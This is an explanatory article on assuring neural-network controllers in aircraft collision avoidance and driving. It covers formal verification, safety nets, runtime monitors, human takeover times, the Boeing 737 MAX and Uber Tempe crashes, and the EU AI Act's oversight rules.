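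Newer programs bound each unit's output above and below with straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, *a* is never more than (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these gives *y* ≤ 1 without any splitting. The lines work better than ranges here because they express *a* and *b* in terms of the same input, so *x* cancels out.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to just one.

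| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" scores better than a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 |
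| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear" or weak left | Refuted for 1 |
| Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 |
| Intruder far away, previous advice strong left | "Clear" | Proved for 1 |

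The proofs that concerned a single network took 5 to 50 hours each. The counterexample for the "weak left" property exposed a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the designers planned to remove it by retraining. The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The designers decided that this was acceptable, so the stated property was wrong and the networks did not need to change.

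### How far verification has scaled

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification programs on the same problems and on computers of equal cost. Eleven teams entered in 2026. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because wrongly reporting a proof is worse than giving no answer. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It computes straight-line bounds for a whole region of inputs and, if these are inconclusive, divides the region and tries again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller regions at once.

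Researchers now test such programs on much larger networks. The image classifiers in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) have between 14.4 and 31.6 million weights, at least a thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. However, the properties checked are usually much narrower. The program typically has to show that a classifier's label for one particular photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, and the result does not apply to other photographs.

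Memory is one practical limit on verification. In tests by Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), verifying a network with a single very wide hidden layer needed about 27 gigabytes on one processor. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved this, but the bounds became far too loose to be useful on deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent. They used this second method to complete a proof for a large image classifier.

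Time is the other limit. A user gives α,β-CROWN a maximum running time, and *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the verifier may return "unknown". An engineer who gets this answer knows neither that the network is safe nor where it fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) states that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem" despite recent progress.

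### What a proof does not cover

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. According to the table above, the networks never give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The formal version covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft. At those speeds they would meet in less than one second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to separate them. The proof is correct, but a pilot would care much more about the advisory half a minute earlier.

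Proofs about a network also assume that its inputs are accurate, but sensors are never exact. ACAS Xu deals with this by calculating scores for several possible positions of the intruder and averaging them, with more weight on the likelier positions. Averaging can break a property that holds for each position separately. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be in either of two positions, and each advisory is scored out of 10. In the first position, a left turn scores 10, "clear" scores 9 and a right turn scores 0. In the second, the scores for the two turns are swapped. "Clear" is not the best choice in either position, but it averages 9 while each turn averages 5, so the system would issue "clear".

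Small differences in arithmetic matter too, because many verifiers assume exact numbers while computers round them. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to a limit may be valid in one program that runs the network and invalid in another. Engineers can leave a margin around the limit, but they also have to verify the version of the network that will fly.

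The most serious gap is between checking one advisory and checking a whole encounter. Each turn changes the next input, so a series of individually reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed this *closed loop* under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

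The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They took every arrangement in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and calculated where both must have been a second earlier. They kept only the earlier positions from which the networks would have commanded the necessary turn, then repeated the calculation. They rounded the inputs before running the networks to make the number of positions finite. A chain of positions that led back to an intruder outside the system's range revealed a possible collision, which they replayed on the original networks without rounding.

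The search found real collisions within a minute. In one, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but it was too late. Katz and colleagues' method would not have revealed this, because the advisory was sensible and the problem was the system's short range. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that designers usually judge such systems by how many collisions they prevent overall, and that a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions.

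Random simulation rarely found such cases. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft converging vertically, the same number of encounters produced 0.07, or about one collision in 14 batches of that size. Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe, but only if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks. These results are for an early prototype, so they do not show that a finished ACAS Xu has the same faults.

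Because a pedestrian detector has no formal specification, engineers can usually prove only its *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an image leave its answer unchanged. Robustness matters because some networks change their answers after alterations too slight for people to notice. But it doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust. The proofs also don't cover fog, which changes far more pixels than they allow for.

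### Safety nets

The collision-avoidance project by Christensen and colleagues avoids most of the difficulty of proof by storing the correct answer for every situation where the network disagrees with a complete table. In operation, a module checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if the current situation is not among them. The developers call the combination a *safety net* and built one for each of two simplified public systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

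| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct from the networks alone, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The two combinations need about 5 and 223 MiB of memory (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes). Christensen and colleagues estimate that a version using only tables would need at least 4,096 MiB, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Their safety nets also produced a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary desktop processor, and ACAS X needs only one result per second.

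The result is correct for every listed situation however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Engineers therefore do not need a statistical bound on the network's errors for these situations. They can also train on all the data without holding any back for testing, because the aim is to memorise a known table rather than handle new cases.

The guarantee applies only to points on the table's grid. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest point. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier safety net by another team divided a smaller problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network throughout each box. This gave a stronger guarantee because it also covered the points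 in between.

The full ACAS Xu is also much larger than HCAS, which fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full system would have around 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If there were again 40 parts and the networks still got 0.35 percent of situations wrong, the list would contain about 170 million exceptions. Even in the compact format they propose for HCAS, which uses 13 bytes per exception, the list would need more than 2 gigabytes. The real error rate could be higher or lower, so it is unclear whether a full-sized version would fit.

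A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table. It can guarantee that the aircraft follows the designers' policy, but someone still has to show that this policy prevents collisions. The method also needs a complete table, so it can't be used for a pedestrian detector, which has no such table.

### Confining a controller while it runs

*Runtime assurance* does not require a list of correct answers. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is approaching a limit. If it is, a switching rule hands control to a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s, and ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with complex functions, follows the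 same pattern.

A drone that must not cross the boundary of an airfield might have a learned controller that plans its route and a fallback that brakes to a hover. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. A rule that switched to the fallback 50 metres from the boundary would be too late if the monitor and fallback took half a second to respond.

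In that half-second the learned controller might, at worst, accelerate towards the boundary. If it can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the drone covers 10.5 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 60.5 metres to stop, which makes 71 metres in all. If the position estimate can be wrong by 5 metres, the switch has to happen 76 metres from the boundary. The general rule is to switch while the fallback can still keep the machine safe, whatever the complex controller does before the switch takes effect.

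With this design, engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch, the fallback and their model of how the drone moves, including in wind, but they do not need to prove anything about the network. They also need a rule for returning control to the network, because a drone that switched back as soon as it had slowed down might repeatedly lurch towards the boundary. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* is more ambitious and looks for regions that a machine under a learned controller provably never leaves once inside. If engineers can find such a region, they can rely less on the fallback.

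A monitor might have prevented one of the ACAS Xu collisions by projecting both flight paths forward and rejecting a turn that brought the aircraft closer together than flying straight would. It might not have saved the slow drone that detected a fast intruder too late, because by then there may have been no manoeuvre that would have avoided the collision.

### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the controller and monitor fail independently and the fallback always works, the whole system fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

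The controller and monitor may, however, rely on the same altimeter, power supply or map. Let λ be the controller's failure rate, *c* the share of its failures in which a shared cause also blinds the monitor, and *m* the share of the remaining failures that the monitor misses. The combined rate is

λ × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

If a shared cause makes the monitor miss 1 percent of the controller's failures, the rate of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is 11 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Making the monitor a thousand times better at catching the other failures would lower the rate only to about 10⁻⁶. To reach the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ with this controller, engineers would have to keep shared causes below one in 100,000 controller failures, even if the monitor caught all the others.

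By the 3 / *p* rule, showing from experience that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of failures takes 300 failures without a miss. A controller that fails once in 10,000 hours would have to run for 3 million hours to produce that many. Engineers can get results much sooner by introducing faults deliberately, but this tests only the shared causes of failure they have thought of. They can reduce the number of unknown shared causes by giving the monitor its own sensors, computer and power supply, and by keeping it simple enough to analyse.

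### False alarms and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that triggers easily will miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms. If it checks once a second and wrongly triggers on one check in a million, it will raise a false alarm about every 278 hours. With the same controller as before, that makes 36 false alarms for each real failure. Suppose the fallback is an emergency landing, and one in 10,000 such landings ends in disaster. False alarms would then cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ disasters per hour, more than three times the rate of missed failures in the independent case. The current airliner system often gives false alerts, according to Christensen and colleagues, and ACAS X is meant to reduce the extra work they create for pilots.

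Some monitors check whether the network's input resembles its training data. This is partly easy for ACAS Xu, since a program can reject a speed or distance outside the stated range. For images, engineers usually score how unusual each one is and set a threshold. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* warns that with simple detectors the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap considerably, so any threshold will misclassify some of each.

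With a camera taking ten images a second, a detector that caught 95 percent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar ones would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 were unfamiliar, it would correctly flag only three or four in the same hour. Engineers could wait for several flagged images in a row before switching, but false alarms, like other errors on video, would tend to come in runs. Waiting also uses up time that the fallback may need.

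It isn't always clear what should count as unfamiliar. A runway detector may have trained on dry runways by day and by night and on wet ones by day, but never on a wet runway at night, so only the combination is new. *Towards a Framework* suggests withholding some combinations from training and using them as a test. It also describes *feature collapse*, in which a network's internal description of a new kind of image becomes indistinguishable from that of a familiar one. A monitor that relies on this description to spot unfamiliar images will miss the difference.

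Networks can also estimate their own uncertainty, but an estimate that is right on average can be wrong in particular conditions. A network might be too confident at dusk and too cautious at noon, and the two errors would cancel out in the overall figures, so testers have to check each condition separately. Even a monitor that detected every unfamiliar input would miss the network's mistakes on familiar ones. The ACAS Xu networks disagreed with their table in situations they had been trained on, so a monitor also has to check the output or its consequences.

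### When there is no simple safe fallback

Runtime assurance works best when the machine can reach a safe state with a simple action, as when a train brakes or a drone hovers. An airliner about to land has no such action, because even climbing away requires enough fuel, working engines and a clear path. When an aircraft risks colliding with another, turning, climbing and flying straight on can each be the wrong choice, depending on where the other aircraft is.

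A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer, but the car then has to find the lane markings and avoid other vehicles, which requires much of the same learned vision that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. A second, simpler sensor can help by detecting solid objects ahead without identifying them. It might also make the car brake hard for a floating plastic bag, and the driver behind might not react in time.

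Monitoring can present the same difficulty. Checking whether a drone is near a boundary takes a little arithmetic, but checking whether a detector has missed a pedestrian means finding the pedestrian, which is the detector's own task. Runtime assurance is therefore most convincing where a conventional controller could already do the job safely and the learned one does it more smoothly or cheaply. When only a learned component or a person can do a task, designers often make a person the fallback.

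## When a person is supposed to stay in control

A person can back up a machine only if they can see what matters, understand it, have time to act, and have a command that the system obeys. A driver who notices that the car is steering the wrong way and knows how to correct it will still crash if a lorry is half a second away.

A person can have formal authority over a machine without being able to control it. The two professional pilots on the King Air that landed itself in Colorado could have switched off Emergency Autoland and flown the approach themselves. A passenger beside an unconscious pilot could switch the system off just as easily, but would then be in charge of an aircraft they could not fly.

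The usual names for human oversight describe a person's authority. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes four arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the system needs explicit approval before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself and a supervisor steps in only in exceptional cases. With a human *in command*, a person sets the goals and limits in advance. A *fully automated* system runs with no routine human involvement. An employee who has to approve 500 recommendations an hour is in the loop, but has about seven seconds for each. EASA tells aviation authorities that putting a person in the loop is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

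### How carmakers rate a driver's chances

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the possible injuries (up to S3), for how much of the time a car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to E4), and for *controllability*, which is how easily people could avoid the harm. A hazard is rated C1 if at least 99 percent of drivers can usually avoid the harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of C2 as 90 percent or more of drivers or other road users. Hazards that are harder to control are rated C3. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, points out that a pedestrian, and not only the driver, may be able to avoid the harm by jumping clear.

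Suppose a lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, malfunctions on a motorway and steers the car into the next lane. A crash could kill people (S3), and many cars spend a large part of their time on fast roads (E4). With those two ratings fixed, the assurance level depends only on controllability. The driver behaviours in the table are illustrative, but the levels come from the standard.

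| What the driver is doing | Controllability | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with both hands, against a weak motor | C1: at least 99% avoid harm | ASIL B |
| Watching the road with hands in lap | C2: at least 90% avoid harm | ASIL C |
| Reading, with no view of the road | C3: fewer than 90% avoid harm | ASIL D |

Out of 1,000 malfunctions rated C1, drivers would fail to prevent harm in at most 10. For C2 the limit is 100, and for C3 drivers might fail in nearly all 1,000. Engineers have to work more rigorously to prevent a malfunction when the driver can do less about it.

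Engineers can also make the car easier to control by limiting how hard the system can steer. In its analysis of lane-centring systems, NHTSA describes a limit on steering torque, for example 3 newton-metres, that lets the driver overpower the system. Countering that torque at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel takes about the force needed to hold up 1.6 kilograms. The limit also restricts how sharp a bend the system can steer through, so a more capable system may be harder to override.

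The method's weak point is the evidence for the rating. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the motor maker Protean Electric, calls controllability the critical factor in setting the level but finds it unclear how engineers should justify the class they choose. Even if all 20 drivers in a simulator experiment regain control, the result supports a success rate of only about 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting C1 would take about 300 drivers with no failures, and the drivers would have to be as tired and distracted as those on real roads.

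If the car has no driver, other road users may still be able to react, but they can seldom prevent a crash with a car that swerves into them. Engineers would therefore normally have to assume C3. If drivers used to prevent harm in 99 percent of malfunctions, removing them makes each malfunction up to 100 times as likely to hurt someone. Malfunctions must then become rarer by the same factor to keep the risk the same.

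In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) confirm that the assurance level of some hazards changes with the level of automation. They also treat driver disengagement as foreseeable misuse of the system, particularly at Level 2, where the driver remains responsible. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a C1 rating just by instructing drivers to pay attention.

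### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people tend to be a weak fallback where designers depend on them most. She drew mainly on industrial process control and aviation. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, yet leave those operators every task they could not work out how to automate. The operators are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

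Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over is also hard because manual skill and knowledge of how to deal with unusual situations fade without use. People also need time to understand what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time. The automatic controller may also have been compensating for a growing fault, so that the operator sees the fault only when the controller can no longer make up for it.

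Companies often install a machine because it decides faster than people or takes more factors into account. The person checking its decisions then cannot work out the right answer in time to compare it with the machine's, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

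Even if she is right, automation can make a plant safer, because a machine that almost never fails can more than make up for an operator who is out of practice. But her argument undermines a common calculation. If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and operators handle 99 failures in 100, the plant should have one accident in a million hours. An operator who works 1,700 hours a year, however, would meet such a failure about once in six years, so a success rate measured on people in regular practice would no longer apply. Simulator training can restore some of the practice, but only for faults that someone has foreseen.

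### Experiments on supervision

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect of reliable automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They had 24 people track a target and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while a program watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the program missed. They caught about a third of these when the program's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. The participants in the first experiment therefore missed faults mainly because they chose, perhaps unconsciously, to spend their attention on the other tasks.

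The program in that experiment missed at least one fault in eight, far more than any acceptable safety system would. Supervisors of real systems see failures much less often and have even less reason to keep checking, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how well they perform.

Experts with time to think can also accept a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists. This is a warning for breast screening programmes that keep a radiologist mainly to catch the software's mistakes, although the experiment included many more wrong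 suggestions than a good product would make.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the enforcement of oversight duties, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. It attributes 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. This share is compatible with AI having reduced the total number of errors.

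Keeping drivers attentive does not solve the problem either. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a nearly faultless automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The researchers explained the system's limits beforehand, and reminders kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in its path, either a stationary car or a large bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit it while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to react, which a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected.

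### Five seconds at motorway speed

Researchers have measured *takeover time*, the delay between a car's takeover request and the driver's response, in dozens of simulators. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

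*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reported longer times. In a simulator at 70 miles per hour, 26 people needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency. The typical time was about four and a half seconds for those who had been watching the road and six for those who had been reading. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that after taking back control, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

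At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres a second, so it covers about 167 metres in five seconds. If it then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 69 metres to stop. The table shows how far ahead a car must recognise a blocked lane if it relies on a driver to brake.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 90 m | 159 m |
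| 5 seconds | 167 m | 236 m |
| 10 seconds | 333 m | 403 m |
| 26 seconds | 867 m | 936 m |

If the sensors recognise a stopped lorry 200 metres away, the driver has 3.9 seconds before braking must begin. That is longer than the average of 2.7 seconds, but it would be too short for the typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. At 60 km/h, the original speed limit in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver would have about 11 seconds with the same sensors. A manufacturer that wants its cars to go faster must either equip them to recognise obstacles much earlier or build a car that can stop safely by itself.

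In simpler systems, a safeguard meant to prevent handover problems can cause one. NHTSA assumes that lane centring at Levels 1 and 2 switches off when the driver seems inattentive, and cites an owner's manual stating that this may happen within five seconds. This gives a lazy driver a reason to hold the wheel, but a driver who has fainted loses steering assistance when they most need it, and in some designs the speed control keeps running. The analysts list improper transfer of control as a separate hazard, which includes drivers' confusion about who is steering and moments when neither the driver nor the car is steering.

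The commands also differ between cars. Touching the brake, indicating or turning the wheel sharply may suspend lane centring or switch it off, and manufacturers have not standardised the response. A driver who changes cars may therefore get a different result from the same command.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX with flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The software could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. If the pilots countered it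 with the electric trim switches, it could start again after five seconds.

The pilots could see the trim wheels beside their knees turn whenever the tail moved, and they could feel the nose dropping. But the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and the crew had conflicting readings of speed and altitude. The alert that Boeing had intended to show disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft.

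The pilots also could not understand MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement. Nobody on board had reason to know that the software existed. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

The crew could have stopped the automatic trim with a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the tail trim. Pulling back on the control column, a more instinctive response, no longer worked. On earlier 737s it interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had the same formal authority and the same faulty sensor. They also had a colleague observing in the cockpit, and they eventually used the cut-out switches and landed safely.

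Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the tail within a few seconds. Partly for that reason, Boeing rated the failure in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement without simulating the failed sensor and all the alerts that came with it. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. As with controllability in cars, an optimistic assumption about how people would react had lowered the safety requirements for the system.

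Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing had already told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had ordered them to brief pilots on the cut-out switches. Flight data show that the crew used the switches. They then had to turn the trim wheel by hand, but at high speed the air loads kept them from moving it far enough. Power to the trim later returned, and MCAS lowered the nose again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it had contributed but argued that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's handling of thrust and trim. Even on the NTSB's view, knowing about the software had not been enough for this crew. Losing time also reduced their control, because the trim wheel, their main remaining way to correct the aircraft, became too heavy to use as the aircraft sped up.

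### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had an employee in the driving seat whose job was to catch the system's mistakes. According to the NTSB's report (2019), the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its sensors detected the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

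The car detected a likely collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the car would only slow gently and warn the operator. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres away.

The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The brake and steering wheel worked, and she could have seen the pedestrian in time if she had been watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

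It also named Uber's poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had originally put two people in each car but had removed one a few months earlier. The remaining operator had to watch a system that seldom required her to intervene, on familiar roads at night, which is close to the situation Bainbridge described. Nothing showed her that the software was having difficulty classifying an object. If she waited for the car to alert her, she had a fifth of a second to react, so she had real control only while she paid as much attention as if she were driving, throughout the shift.

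Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Looking at a phone was a serious breach of her duties, but a company that relies on uninterrupted attention should expect lapses. A second safeguard, though also prone to lapses, would have cost little.

The car, a Volvo, came with one such safeguard, automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off when its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system active. The NTSB reports that the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

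### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though these duties do not apply yet. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article lists what the overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate, and the list covers three of the four conditions.

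| What overseers must be able to do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | See, understand |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Understand |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understand |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Command |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Command |
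| (no item) | Time |

A court might well interpret "effectively" as requiring enough time to act. But a provider could follow the list item by item and still give excellent training and a reliable stop button to someone who has a fifth of a second to press it. The item on stopping also depends on there being a safe way to halt, which an airliner in flight doesn't have.

Knowing about automation bias helps, but it protects people only weakly. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, 21 drivers hit the obstacle even though they had been told about their car's limits. Article 14 would do more for safety if regulators asked for experiments that expose overseers to realistic failures and measure how many they catch.

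Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. A hospital could therefore breach the Act if a junior doctor needed a manager's permission to reject the software's advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, rather than that a person be present. It adds that, until late 2027, whether a person can actually take over from the system will depend on contracts, if on anything.

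### Remote and delegated oversight in aviation

Article 108 of the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. In response, EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's 239-page draft guidance of June 2026, describes two forms of oversight for systems that run without a user present. Under *remote oversight*, a person steps in from a distance when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring and imitates an attentive human.

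A remote overseer sees only what the aircraft transmits and can command it only while the data link works. The greater difficulty is that the overseer relies on the software to raise an alert. In Tempe the software misjudged the situation and did not detect its error, so it raised no useful alarm. A person who waits for alarms cannot correct such an error. Remote oversight suits slowly developing problems that the machine can detect, such as a closed destination airport or a failing battery with an hour of charge left.

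Staffing matters as well. Suppose one person oversees 20 aircraft, each aircraft raises an alert once every ten hours, and each alert takes five minutes to resolve. The overseer is busy for about ten minutes in every hour, so roughly one alert in six has to wait. That may be acceptable if the alerts are unrelated, but if a thunderstorm causes all 20 aircraft to raise alerts at once, the last alert waits 95 minutes.

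Delegating oversight to another automatic system avoids human boredom and slow reactions. But that overseer is an elaborate runtime monitor, and the same cause can make both it and the system it monitors fail.

According to the blog, both forms of oversight are meant to satisfy Article 14. This is easy to accept for remote oversight but harder for oversight by a machine, because the article refers to natural persons. One possible answer is that people still set the limits and can ground the fleet, which makes them humans in command. Aviation law also leaves some room, since the Commission is asked under Article 108 to take the requirements into account, and Article 14 does not apply to aircraft directly. But people who only set limits and can ground the fleet could not correct a particular wrong decision in time. Comments on the draft closed in August, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for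 More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

### When removing the person is safer

People also sometimes override machines that are right. On 1 July 2002, two airliners were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany, and the automatic collision-avoidance system instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the automatic instruction even if a controller contradicts it. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they now have little discretion over its direction.

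A simple comparison shows when a supervisor does more harm than good. Let *e* be the rate of dangerous errors by the machine, *r* the share that the supervisor corrects, and *w* the rate at which the supervisor causes an accident by interfering with a correct decision. Keeping the supervisor prevents more accidents than it causes only if

*e* × *r* > *w*

Suppose the machine makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, and the supervisor corrects half of these errors but causes an accident by interfering once in 100,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, the supervisor prevents five accidents and causes one. Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it errs once in a million hours, and the supervisor, who has grown used to its success, corrects only a fifth of the errors. If harmful interference is as frequent as before, the supervisor now causes 50 accidents for each one prevented.

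The objection to human control is correct in principle, and it gets stronger as machines improve. But to act on it, a company has to know *e* fairly well. Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of driving without a human at the wheel, so it has a serious case for removing the driver on the streets where its cars operate. The designers of an airliner system cannot measure an error rate anywhere near as low as the aviation limit, so they would be removing the crew based on an assumed number. Boeing's engineers also believed that a dangerous MCAS failure was very unlikely. On the day before the Lion Air crash, three people in the cockpit saved the aircraft from such a failure.

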